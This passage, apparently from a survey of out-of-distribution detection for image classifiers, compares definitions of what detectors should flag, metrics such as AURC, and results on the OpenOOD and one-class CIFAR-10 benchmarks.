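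Shift detection uses the literal meaning of "distribution" and counts any change as OOD. Researchers have mostly adopted this definition through their experimental designs, without arguing for it at length. The experiments on Generalized ODIN, for example, included covariate-shifted images as outliers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) lists other studies that added noise to test images, changed their brightness, or used rainy and snowy roads as outliers for a system trained on sunny ones. The motive is that bad weather and failing sensors can be dangerous even when every object is familiar.

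It is hard to decide how different a familiar object must look before a detector should flag it. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10's test images in steps, and a ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Nothing in the images themselves shows at which step they become out-of-distribution.

Failure detection avoids that question by asking whether the classifier is right. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the images it labels correctly:

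D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the true label. The detector should flag everything outside D_f. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, support the same goal. They point out that most OOD papers give catching a classifier's failures as their purpose, but then test whether the detector can tell which dataset an image came from. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* also makes the definition depend on the model. If a better classifier recognised the drawn dog, its detector should accept the drawing.

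To show how far the definitions differ, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true OOD labels as its output. In 18 tests where the outliers were images from new classes, this detector caught a median of just under 93% of the classifier's errors. It missed the errors on ordinary test images because those images were in-distribution.

The percentage of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends heavily on how many outliers the test contains. A classifier that is 94% accurate on 10,000 ID images makes 600 errors on them. If the test also includes 10,000 outliers, each counted as an error, a perfect detector catches 94% of all errors. With 100 outliers, it catches only 14%.

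Failure detection has its own drawback, since it counts lucky guesses as successes. If a two-class classifier guesses at random on very blurred images, it will be right about half the time. The detector should then accept the images the classifier got right and flag the rest, although only luck separates the two groups.

### Full-spectrum detection

Full-spectrum detection is new-class detection with altered images of known classes added to the ID side. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues start with 45,000 ordinary validation images and add three datasets:

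- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. The benchmark uses 10,000 of these images, sampled evenly from the 75 combinations.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs, which its creators collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

The outliers stay the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the ID images. The table gives results for near-OOD outliers. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class, and MOS sorts the classes into groups of related ones and classifies within each group. The last column follows from the other two because the AUROC for a mixed set of ID images is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size.

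| Detector | Standard test | Full-spectrum test | Added images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 76.02% | 60.79% | 47% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 50% |
| MOS | 72.85% | 66.17% | 60% |

On average, the softmax baseline scored the added images of known classes as slightly more likely to be out-of-distribution than images of new classes. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC. MOS lost the least and went from three points behind the baseline to five points ahead. Training with AugMix, which uses mixtures of distorted copies of each image, also helped. It raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC to 69.66%, the highest near-OOD result in the benchmark.

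Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors are too sensitive to changes that don't affect the class. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on the full ID side, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the added images. The classifier therefore mislabels roughly two thirds of the added images, yet the test counts it as an error when the detector flags them. Under failure detection, flagging them would be correct.

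### Separating the two kinds of shift

William Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to differ from ImageNet-1K in class but not in style. They started with the full ImageNet database and removed the ImageNet-1K classes and every class above or below them in the WordNet hierarchy. They also removed all living things because the hierarchy is unreliable for them. For example, it doesn't record that cattle are herbivores.

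A classifier trained on dogs and cars may have learned only to tell animals from vehicles. A horse would then be a new class by label, but to the classifier it would be closer to an odd-looking dog. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues identified the broadest categories that would still separate ImageNet's classes, and excluded new classes that fell inside them. After about 26 hours of checking by hand, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained. The dataset is unusually clean, but it cannot be used to measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar animals.

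Newer detectors barely beat the softmax baseline on these outliers, if at all. They had looked much better on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different photo collection. ASH-B's average AUROC there was 5.5 points above the baseline's, and ViM's was 4.3 points above. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the methods disagreed most and found that ViM tended to flag pictures that resembled textures, and ASH-B those that resembled text.

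They then measured how many correct answers a detector rejects in order to catch new classes. They set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted the correctly classified images it also flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary images | Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Largest logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
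| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

Like the blurred dog, these are all images that the classifier labelled correctly. Flagging them is a mistake under both new-class and failure detection, and every newer detector in the table made this mistake more often than the baseline on altered images. The extra flags would be an improvement only under shift detection.

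Some of the detectors' sensitivity to pixel-level changes is present even without training. Yang and colleagues applied the detectors to ResNet-50s with random weights. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was close to 50%, as expected when no image is more familiar to the network than another. But the detectors still tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones.

The definition of what a detector should flag can affect AUROC more than the choice of detector does. With ImageNet-R as the known classes and ImageNet-OOD as the new ones, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 48.0% for detecting new classes. When the task was to separate correctly classified renditions from everything else, its AUROC was 76.1% on the same images with the same scores. ViM's rose from 35.9% to 67.1%.

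### Measuring the errors that remain

An AUROC for failure detection treats the classifier's errors as the positive class. Jaeger and colleagues object that a worse classifier can score higher on this metric. Some detection methods change how the classifier trains, and therefore which mistakes it makes. If a method adds errors that are easy to detect, its AUROC goes up even though the classifier has become less accurate.

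They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), a metric from selective classification, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of images that the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate among the accepted images. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, gives a simple way to compute the area. One sorts the N images from least to most suspicious and calculates

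AURC = (1/N) · Σ_k R_k

where R_k is the error rate among the first k images. Lower is better.

Suppose a classifier labels an ordinary car, an ordinary dog and the blurred dog correctly, but mislabels the drawn dog and the horse. If the detector ranks the images in that order, from least to most suspicious, the five error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is 0.13. If it swaps the blurred dog and the drawn dog, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is 0.20. Both rankings put the horse last, so both have a perfect AUROC for new-class detection.

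Two reference points make an AURC easier to interpret. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) notes that a random score has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate. Here that is 0.40. A perfect ranking keeps the risk at zero until coverage reaches the classifier's accuracy, after which only errors are left to accept. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023) plots this for an ImageNet transformer, whose best possible curve starts to rise at 84% coverage.

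Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare scores from several research areas under many kinds of shift. The table gives part of their results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, with AURC as a percentage. "New varieties" means unfamiliar members of a known class, such as poodles when all the dogs in training were hounds. For tests with new classes, they leave out misclassified ID images, so flagging those images doesn't affect a detector's result.

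| Test | Softmax baseline | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New varieties | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

The other two scores beat the softmax baseline only on new classes, and even there the Mahalanobis detector did not do so reliably. On wildlife camera photographs with some species held out, its AURC was 36.0%, worse than the baseline's 26.7%. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method they tested beat softmax scores across a realistic range of failures.

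AURC also changed the result of an earlier comparison. ConfidNet, an add-on trained to predict whether the classifier is right, had a higher failure AUROC on CIFAR than the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout. But Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated predictions while randomly switching off parts of the network, also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score with dropout had the better AURC, 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

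Some earlier work may have underrated the softmax baseline because of rounding error. When a network is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1, so many images get the same score. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the baseline's failure AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax also reduces the rounding.

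A developer must still choose a single threshold, even when a detector is evaluated by an average over all of them. Gogulapati chose thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%, using a statistical upper bound calculated from 1,000 labelled images. With entropy, a measure of how spread out the softmax probabilities are, a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 84.8% of test images and misclassified 2.1% of those. Adding a feature-distance signal reduced the share accepted to 80.6%. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold on the distance score met the target. These results come from a single training run on unaltered images. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it does not cover drawings of dogs or horses.

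### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that detecting new classes with an ordinary classifier is fundamentally misconceived. Their cat-and-dog experiment, described earlier, showed that a network may not learn the features that separate a new class from a known one. Similarly, a network that tells dogs from cars by fur and wheels may confidently classify a horse as a dog.

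Even when the features do capture the difference, the detector has no way to select the relevant ones. Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated a given outlier dataset from ImageNet-1K, which raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But on one transformer, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Lee and Kang similarly found that fitted detectors transfer poorly between outlier datasets.

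A generative model of the training data has the same problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x is an outlier depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), and such a model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution centred on 0 and outliers from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging larger numbers gives an AUROC of 92%, but requires knowing that the outliers are on the right. Scoring each point by the true ID density gives only about 86%, because it also flags large negative values.

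They also tested several proposed remedies:

- **An extra class for outliers.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters or mice.
- **Outlier exposure.** It improved detection of most new classes but lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. In the running example, learning to flag the horse could make the classifier worse at recognising the blurred dog.
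- **Model uncertainty.** Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how unsure the training data leave the model about its parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulates, although new classes are as common as before.
- **Scale.** Larger pretrained networks did better, but slowly. With the largest DINOv2 model, even a linear classifier trained on the outliers fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD.

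Li and colleagues call that last shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If outliers surrounded the ID images in feature space, a distance score could separate them even though a linear classifier couldn't. The critique does establish that training on known classes doesn't guarantee recognising new ones. But an AUROC of 90% on realistic outliers would still be valuable, however the detector achieved it.

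Balachandran found that a benchmark's "outlier" class was in the training data. The paper responds directly to the critique and presents this finding as complementary to it, not as a refutation. Li and colleagues describe a limit that remains on clean benchmarks, whereas retraining without the leaked class removed the fault that Balachandran found. A poor result may therefore come from the test rather than the detector's design. Balachandran also agrees with Li and colleagues that replacing the Mahalanobis detector's covariance matrix with a cruder one can improve detection.

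Li and colleagues also criticise shift detection. Engineers design and train networks to recognise a dog even when it moves or blurs, so using the same network's output to detect blur works against that design. For mild changes, Li and colleagues would usually prefer a classifier that still labels the image correctly to a detector that flags it.

### Which disagreements can experiments settle?

Experiments can measure how sensitive a score is to blur and how much information a network's features carry about new classes. The blur evidence against the newer scores is fairly strong for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, but more limited for other architectures. The answer for new classes keeps changing as pretraining improves. The softmax baseline leads in failure detection in experiments so far, but a new score could outperform it.

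Whether a detector should flag the drawn dog depends on how the flag will be used, so no experiment can settle it. A team collecting pictures of new classes wants the horse, and drawings of dogs would waste its annotators' time. An operator who acts on the classifier's answers needs to catch both the drawn dog and the ordinary dog that the classifier misread. A technician who maintains the camera wants the blurred photograph of a dog flagged, even though the classifier labeled it correctly. A single score with one threshold can't serve both the operator and the technician, because the operator wants that photograph accepted.

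Researchers can at least report results under more than one definition of what a detector should flag, with little extra work. Guérin and colleagues point out that researchers can already evaluate failure detection on most existing OOD datasets, because the labels exist and the classifier's predictions are easy to compute. If a paper published the score, true class, predicted class and source dataset for every image, readers could apply whichever definition fits their use.

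## What did OpenOOD standardise, and what did it find?

Even researchers who agreed on what a detector should flag tested their detectors on different images. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers from the leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found no consistent pattern. Two papers could both report an average AUROC for CIFAR-10 without sharing any outlier datasets.

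OpenOOD is a set of benchmarks, rules and shared code meant to make out-of-distribution detection results comparable. Its first version came out in 2022, but Zhang and colleagues found that evaluations remained inconsistent after that, and that several papers still used the badly resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images.

### How much the datasets matter

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared the softmax baseline, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 dataset pairs. They used the same network design and training procedure throughout and tuned nothing on outliers. They then repeated the experiment with only a tenth of the training images. These are the numbers of pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another:

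| Comparison | All training images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats the baseline | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats the baseline | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

A researcher could therefore have put either ODIN or Mahalanobis ahead by picking suitable pairs. The reversal with fewer images probably happens because the Mahalanobis detector has to estimate a covariance matrix. For a network with 512 features, this matrix has more than 131,000 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images.

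Tajwar and colleagues also built two artificial datasets of points on a plane to show that the disagreement isn't just due to implementation details. In one, the outliers are far from both the ID points and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier is most confident there, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has 100%. In the other, the outliers are close to the boundary, with a few stray ID points nearby. The softmax score then has an AUROC of 100% and the distance score has 32.5%.

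They conclude that no method is inherently better and that researchers should look for narrower problems on which methods behave consistently. The counts support a milder conclusion, since both newer detectors beat the baseline on 14 of 16 pairs when given all the training data. The counts also don't measure the size of each win.

### Two versions

Yang and colleagues assembled nine benchmarks for version 1. Four were for OOD detection, with MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K as the ID datasets. Four were for open-set recognition and each split a single dataset by class. The last was for finding defects in manufactured objects. The code included 35 methods, 22 of them from OOD detection and the rest from neighbouring fields.

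Yang and colleagues wanted to compare methods across these fields. Anomaly detectors can run on an OOD test by ignoring the class labels, but detectors that need a trained classifier can't run on the defect benchmark, because its training images have no class labels.

Zhang and colleagues released OpenOOD version 1.5 in 2023 and published the journal version in 2024. Version 1.5 concentrates on OOD detection and on larger datasets. Its four standard benchmarks use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K as the ID datasets, and the two ImageNet benchmarks also have full-spectrum versions. ImageNet-200 is small enough for researchers to train several networks on it. The paper covers about 40 methods.

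### One benchmark in full

Version 1.5 assigns every image in the CIFAR-10 benchmark a role:

| Role | Images |
|---|---|
| ID training | 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images |
| ID validation | 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| ID test | The other 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| OOD training (optional) | TIN-597 |
| OOD validation | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes |
| Near-OOD test | CIFAR-100 and the rest of Tiny ImageNet, without images of CIFAR-10's classes |
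| Far-OOD test | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, and Places365 without images of CIFAR-10's classes |

The test then has three steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, for 100 epochs. Repeat this three times from different random starts. Post-hoc detectors use networks with the ordinary classification loss, and training methods use their own.
2. If a post-hoc detector has settings, try every value on a fixed list and keep the one with the highest AUROC on the validation images.
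3. Compute the AUROC for each of the six outlier datasets, average it within the near and far groups, and report the mean and standard deviation over the three runs.

The project provides the trained networks, so a new post-hoc detector can run on exactly the same ones as its predecessors.

Automatic tuning is limited by the list of values it searches. OpenOOD's list for the size of ODIN's change to the image contains only 0.0014 and 0.0028. When Liang and colleagues held out some of CIFAR-100's classes as outliers, their best value was 0.0002. OpenOOD's search could not have selected a value that small, which may help explain why ODIN did worse than the plain softmax score on OpenOOD's near outliers.

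### No single winner

Zhang and colleagues found no method that was consistently best. The differences are largest between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. LogitNorm, in the last row, scales the logits to a fixed length during training to reduce overconfidence.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
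| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| LogitNorm | 92.33% | 96.74% | 74.62% | 91.54% |

On far outliers, ASH was 10 points better than the baseline on ImageNet-1K but 12 points worse on CIFAR-10. On near outliers, the nearest-neighbour score was the best post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10 but was 5 points worse than the baseline on ImageNet-1K.

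The ImageNet-1K results come from a ResNet-50 and the CIFAR-10 results from a ResNet-18, so the network could explain some of the difference. But ImageNet-200 also uses a ResNet-18, and ASH reached 93.90% on its far outliers, the highest of the post-hoc detectors. The smaller network alone therefore does not explain ASH's failure on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a single best method partly to the inconsistent tests researchers had used to develop their methods. Better tests may help, but Tajwar and colleagues' results on artificial datasets suggest that some disagreement about which method is best would remain under any protocol. The position of the outliers relative to the classes varies between datasets, and it affects each score differently.

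### Training methods and data augmentation

Post-hoc detectors had the best results on ImageNet-1K, while training methods led on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10's near outliers, RotPred was the best of the methods that don't use outlier data. It also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, and its AUROC was 92.68%, two points above the nearest-neighbour score. LogitNorm led on far outliers, three points above the best post-hoc detector.

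The advantage is less general than Zhang and colleagues' claim that "training methods excel at small data sets". On CIFAR-100's near outliers, RotPred had an AUROC of 76.43%, almost four points below the softmax baseline.

The ImageNet-1K comparison is also somewhat unfair to training methods. Where no official network was available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 for 30 epochs, which may not be enough for a method designed to be used throughout training. They lacked the computing power to run three of the methods on ImageNet-1K. One of these, NPOS, reached 94.49% on ImageNet-200's far outliers, higher than every post-hoc detector on an ordinarily trained network.

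Training methods can also reduce the classifier's accuracy. The drop was less than one percentage point for most of them, but CSI lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.25% to 61.60%.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set, gave the best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K. Training with AugMix raised ASH's AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%, and the softmax baseline's from 76.02% to 77.49%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied images teach the network to rely on the objects instead of accidental features such as fine texture, which outliers may share.

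This combination seems to work unusually well on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-200, AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC by only half a point, and RegMixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered it by three points.

### Other networks and running costs

Zhang and colleagues compared detectors across architectures. ASH and ReAct were the two best on a ResNet-50, but both did much worse on vision transformers. RMDS, the corrected form of the Mahalanobis detector, worked better on transformers than on ResNets.

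ASH performs much worse on Swin-T, a small transformer, than on ResNet-50. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that ASH on Swin-T had an average AUROC of 45.37% over OpenOOD's five ImageNet outlier datasets and was below chance on every one, while the softmax baseline averaged 82.48%. Averaging Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 results over the same datasets gives 88.7% for ASH and 81.5% for the baseline.

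Newer methods related to ASH have not fully solved this. SCALE, which rescales the features without removing any, averaged 71.08% on Swin-T. *AdaSCALE* adjusts the scaling for each image and reports large gains over SCALE on a ResNet-50 and good averages over eight architectures, but its average on Swin-T was 82.61%, almost the same as the baseline's.

Zhang and colleagues also timed the methods on batches of 200 ImageNet images. The softmax score, the largest logit and ReAct added almost nothing to the classifier's running time. RotPred, ASH and the nearest-neighbour score could take orders of magnitude longer. ASH's slowness is surprising because it only prunes and rescales features, so an efficient implementation might be much faster.

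The nearest-neighbour score also needs memory to store the features of the training images. For ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-50 produces about 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 features each, which take up 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A detector can use a sample of the training images instead, but the main AUROC tables do not account for memory use.

### Mahalanobis distances return

The Mahalanobis detector did badly in version 1.5, with a near-OOD AUROC of 55.44% on ImageNet-1K even in its simpler single-layer form. Scaling the feature vectors to length one made it competitive again. According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), the original distance depends strongly on the length of the vector, so the detector can misclassify outliers with short feature vectors as in-distribution. Pearce and colleagues found that outliers tend to have short vectors, which made this a serious weakness.

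Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add information about the other classes. Their detector starts from the distances d_c between an image and every class centre. With higher meaning more likely OOD, the score is

S(x) = min_c d_c − α · Var_c d_c

where Var_c is the variance over the classes and α is a constant. Suppose there are four classes. A familiar image might have distances of (2, 10, 10, 10), with a variance of 12, and an outlier (8, 10, 10, 10), with a variance of 0.75. The familiar image has both a smaller minimum and a larger variance, so the second term widens the gap between the two scores.

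Kim and Yoon explain the pattern with neural collapse, the tendency of long-trained networks to cluster each class's features around a centre and space the centres evenly. An image close to one centre is then about equally far from all the others. But spacing 1,000 centres perfectly evenly requires at least 999 feature dimensions, and a base-sized vision transformer has 768. Kim and Yoon accordingly found a weaker difference in variance on such networks.

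They followed the version 1.5 protocol and reported the best results among the detectors they compared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, but not on CIFAR-10. VarRatio, Lee and Kang's score without a constant, uses the same two quantities. Lee and Kang compared it with ten other detectors on the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks from their tuning experiments. The table includes GEN, which scores how spread out the highest class probabilities are.

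| Detector | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 77.17% | 85.24% | 78.06% | 74.95% |
| GEN | 79.89% | 90.09% | 78.94% | 77.19% |
| ViM | 76.86% | 91.20% | 75.35% | 81.27% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.93% | 92.28% | 75.38% | 81.23% |
| VarRatio | 81.98% | 93.82% | 76.54% | 82.84% |

VarRatio led three of the four columns even though Lee and Kang chose the constants for GEN and ViM on the test sets, which favours those two detectors. But on CIFAR-100's near outliers, VarRatio was 1.5 points behind the softmax score from 2016. Version 1.5's finding that no detector wins everywhere therefore still holds for these newer detectors.

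Averaging over networks makes the comparison more reliable than testing on a single ResNet-50. The energy score's average AUROC on ImageNet-1K ranged from 52.5% on one network to 90.4% on another, so a test on one network could make it look good or barely better than chance.

### Do new papers follow the protocol?

Many papers take at least some of their comparison figures from OpenOOD's published results. *RankOOD* (2025), which bases its detector on the order in which a network ranks the classes, takes its comparison figures directly from those results. The supplement to the 2026 conference version, *RankOOD* (2026), lists 35 such baselines. Few research groups would have time to rerun that many methods, so being able to reuse results is a benefit of a common benchmark. However, an error or a poor setting in OpenOOD's version of a method carries over into every paper that copies the result.

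Lee and Kang instead wrote their own versions of the baselines and checked them against OpenOOD's figures on the same ResNet-50. On near outliers, their results for the softmax score, largest logit, energy and ViM matched OpenOOD's to within 0.02 points. On far outliers, their results were 0.13 to 1.30 points lower, which they attribute to differences in the images. The close agreement on near outliers is good evidence that OpenOOD's results for these simple scores are reproducible.

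Their CIFAR-100 tests departed from the protocol in several ways. They used the original Tiny ImageNet validation set, without removing overlapping images, and drew their own sample of Places365. They also gave all six outlier datasets equal weight in the average. If they had averaged within the near and far groups first, as some researchers do, VarRatio's overall AUROC would have been 79.7% instead of 80.7%. That one-point difference is as large as many reported improvements, so researchers need to report how they computed the mean even when they use OpenOOD's datasets.

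OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), ranks methods separately on each of the six benchmarks. Researchers submit a method by opening a request on the code site. The code has grown to include more than 60 methods, including SCALE and AdaSCALE, but the latest official release was still version 1.5 in June 2026.

The datasets have also changed somewhat. The OpenOOD project page lists ImageNet-ES among the covariate-shifted images for ImageNet-1K, in addition to the three sets in the version 1.5 paper. Anyone reporting a full-spectrum AUROC therefore needs to list the ID datasets used.

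### Medical images

OpenOOD's main benchmarks use everyday photographs and digits. The code also includes a benchmark of chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. Its near outliers are CT scans and bone X-rays, and its far outliers are digits, textures and ordinary photographs. The far group is a weak test for hospital use, where an X-ray classifier is unlikely to receive handwritten digits.

OpenMIBOOD, a set of medical benchmarks from 2025, has more realistic outliers. One of its tests is based on MIDOG, a collection of microscope images of tumours. Different parts of the collection serve as ID data, covariate-shifted ID data and near outliers. The far outliers include cell images made with a different stain and breast tissue collected with a fine needle. These are still microscope images, so a detector can't succeed just by telling medical images from photographs.

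With this design, someone who knows the medical task also has to decide where covariate shift ends and semantic shift begins, and therefore which changes the classifier should tolerate. A new scanner changes how tissue looks without changing the diagnosis, but a different stain may bring out different structures.

OpenOOD's ranking of detectors is a poor basis for choosing one for medical images. The ranking changes between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, and between a ResNet and a transformer on the same photographs. Medical datasets differ from both of these datasets in content and often in the amount of training data. Changing the amount of training data alone reversed the ranking of ODIN and Mahalanobis in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments.

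### The limits of a fixed benchmark

Anyone can download OpenOOD's test images and test detectors on them as often as they like. The validation set keeps a detector's settings from being fitted to the test outliers, but researchers can still try ten designs and publish the one with the highest test score. Even Zhang and colleagues' 82.16% for ASH with AugMix is probably slightly optimistic, because it is the best of 21 combinations of training recipe and detector in one table.

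It is hard to tell how much overfitting of this kind has occurred. Krumpl and colleagues found that several detectors do best on the usual ResNet-50 recipe, which is consistent with such overfitting but concerns the choice of network more than the choice of images. A direct check would be to test the leading detectors on OpenOOD with outliers collected after those detectors were developed. The 655 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found in ImageNet's validation set could serve, because most of the detectors in OpenOOD are older than that collection.

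A detector's low score may also reflect how it was implemented. OpenOOD reports an AUROC of only 58.66% for the Gram-matrix detector on CIFAR-10's near outliers. Another research group has since published a modified copy of OpenOOD's code in which this detector follows its inventors' original code and uses the network's intermediate layers. Results from that copy would be a fairer test of the method.

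PyTorch-OOD, the main alternative library, had 19 methods in May 2023, about half as many as OpenOOD. Zhang and colleagues rightly criticise it for including the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images and ImageNet-O, whose images were selected to fool one ResNet-50. They also object that it rewards detectors for flagging drawings and corrupted photographs of known classes, but whether that is a flaw depends on how the task is defined. A user who wants warnings about any change in the images would prefer PyTorch-OOD's choice.

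Version 1.5 leaves out detectors based on generative models, because every method in it starts from a classifier. Zhang and colleagues say that generative detectors need their own architectures and training, have not worked at ImageNet's scale, and are generally less competitive. The omission means that OpenOOD's tables contain no evidence about how a newer generative detector would compare.

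## How are one-class and defect-detection benchmarks different?

Unlike OpenOOD's main tests, one-class and defect-detection benchmarks provide only unlabelled images of whatever counts as normal, and the detector must flag everything else. These benchmarks come from anomaly detection, where researchers call ID images "normal" and outliers "anomalies".

### The one-class protocol

The usual one-class benchmark reuses CIFAR-10. Researchers train a detector on the 5,000 training images of one class, such as cats, and test it on all 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 show cats. They repeat this with each of the ten classes as the normal one and average the ten AUROCs.

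Deep SVDD, a detector from 2018, trains a network φ to place all normal images near a fixed point c in feature space. It minimises

(1/n) · Σ_i ‖φ(x_i) − c‖²

and uses a new image's squared distance from c as its OOD score. Nothing in this objective pushes anomalies away from c. A network that sent every possible image to c would have a loss of zero and detect nothing.

Later detectors gave the network something to learn about the normal images. One approach turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to recognise the angle. A network trained on horses learns what an upright horse looks like. It tends to be less certain about the angle of an unfamiliar object, and that uncertainty serves as the score. Tack and colleagues list these mean AUROCs on one-class CIFAR-10:

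| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 58.8% |
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% |
| Geometric transformations | 86.0% |
| Rotation and translation prediction | 90.1% |
| CSI | 94.3% |

The detector CSI builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to place two altered copies of the same image close together and copies of different images far apart. The alterations include cropping, mirroring and colour changes. CSI also adds rotated copies but treats them as different images, so a rotated horse serves as a mild, artificial outlier. It also trains the network to recognise the rotation.

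The basic version of its score compares an image's feature vector z(x) with those of the training images x_m:

S(x) = −max_m cos(z(x), z(x_m)) · ‖z(x)‖

An image looks normal if its vector is long and points in nearly the same direction as a training image's vector. The full score also uses the rotated copies and the network's predictions of their rotation angles.

CSI's performance depends heavily on how it uses the rotations. Ordinary contrastive learning had a mean AUROC of 87.9%. Treating rotated copies as the same image lowered it to 76.5%, and treating them as different images raised it to 94.3%. But rotation doesn't help when the normal images look much the same at any angle. On a test with textures, CSI did worse than ordinary contrastive learning when it used rotation and better when it used added noise.

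### What the average hides

Each of the nine anomaly classes has the same number of test images, so a detector's AUROC is the plain average of its AUROCs against the nine classes. The cat detector's 86.4% combines 92.8% against ships with 67.0% against dogs. Seven of CSI's 90 pairs are below 80%, including these:

| Normal class | Anomalies | AUROC | AUROC with roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 67.0% | 90.3% |
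| Deer | Horse | 69.0% | 94.2% |
| Truck | Car | 72.3% | 95.0% |
| Airplane | Car | 74.1% | 99.3% |

Tack and colleagues say the confusions match human intuition, which is true of cats and dogs but hardly of airplanes and cars. Similarity between two classes also can't fully explain the confusions, since a detector trained on cats often accepts dogs, while one trained on dogs usually rejects cats. This may be because CIFAR-10's cat pictures are more varied, so a detector trained on them learns a broader definition of normal.

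### Is a single normal class realistic?

A production line that makes one product has a single normal class, but its anomalies are damaged copies of that product rather than different kinds of object, such as the ships and trucks in CIFAR-10. When cats are the normal class, a detector can do well on most of the CIFAR-10 test by learning roughly what kind of thing a cat is, but that would not help it find a cat with a torn ear.

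The reverse set-up treats nine classes as normal and holds one out as the anomaly. Ahmed and Courville recommended a version of this with class labels. The task is harder without labels, because the detector must accept many different kinds of object without information about which images belong to the same class.

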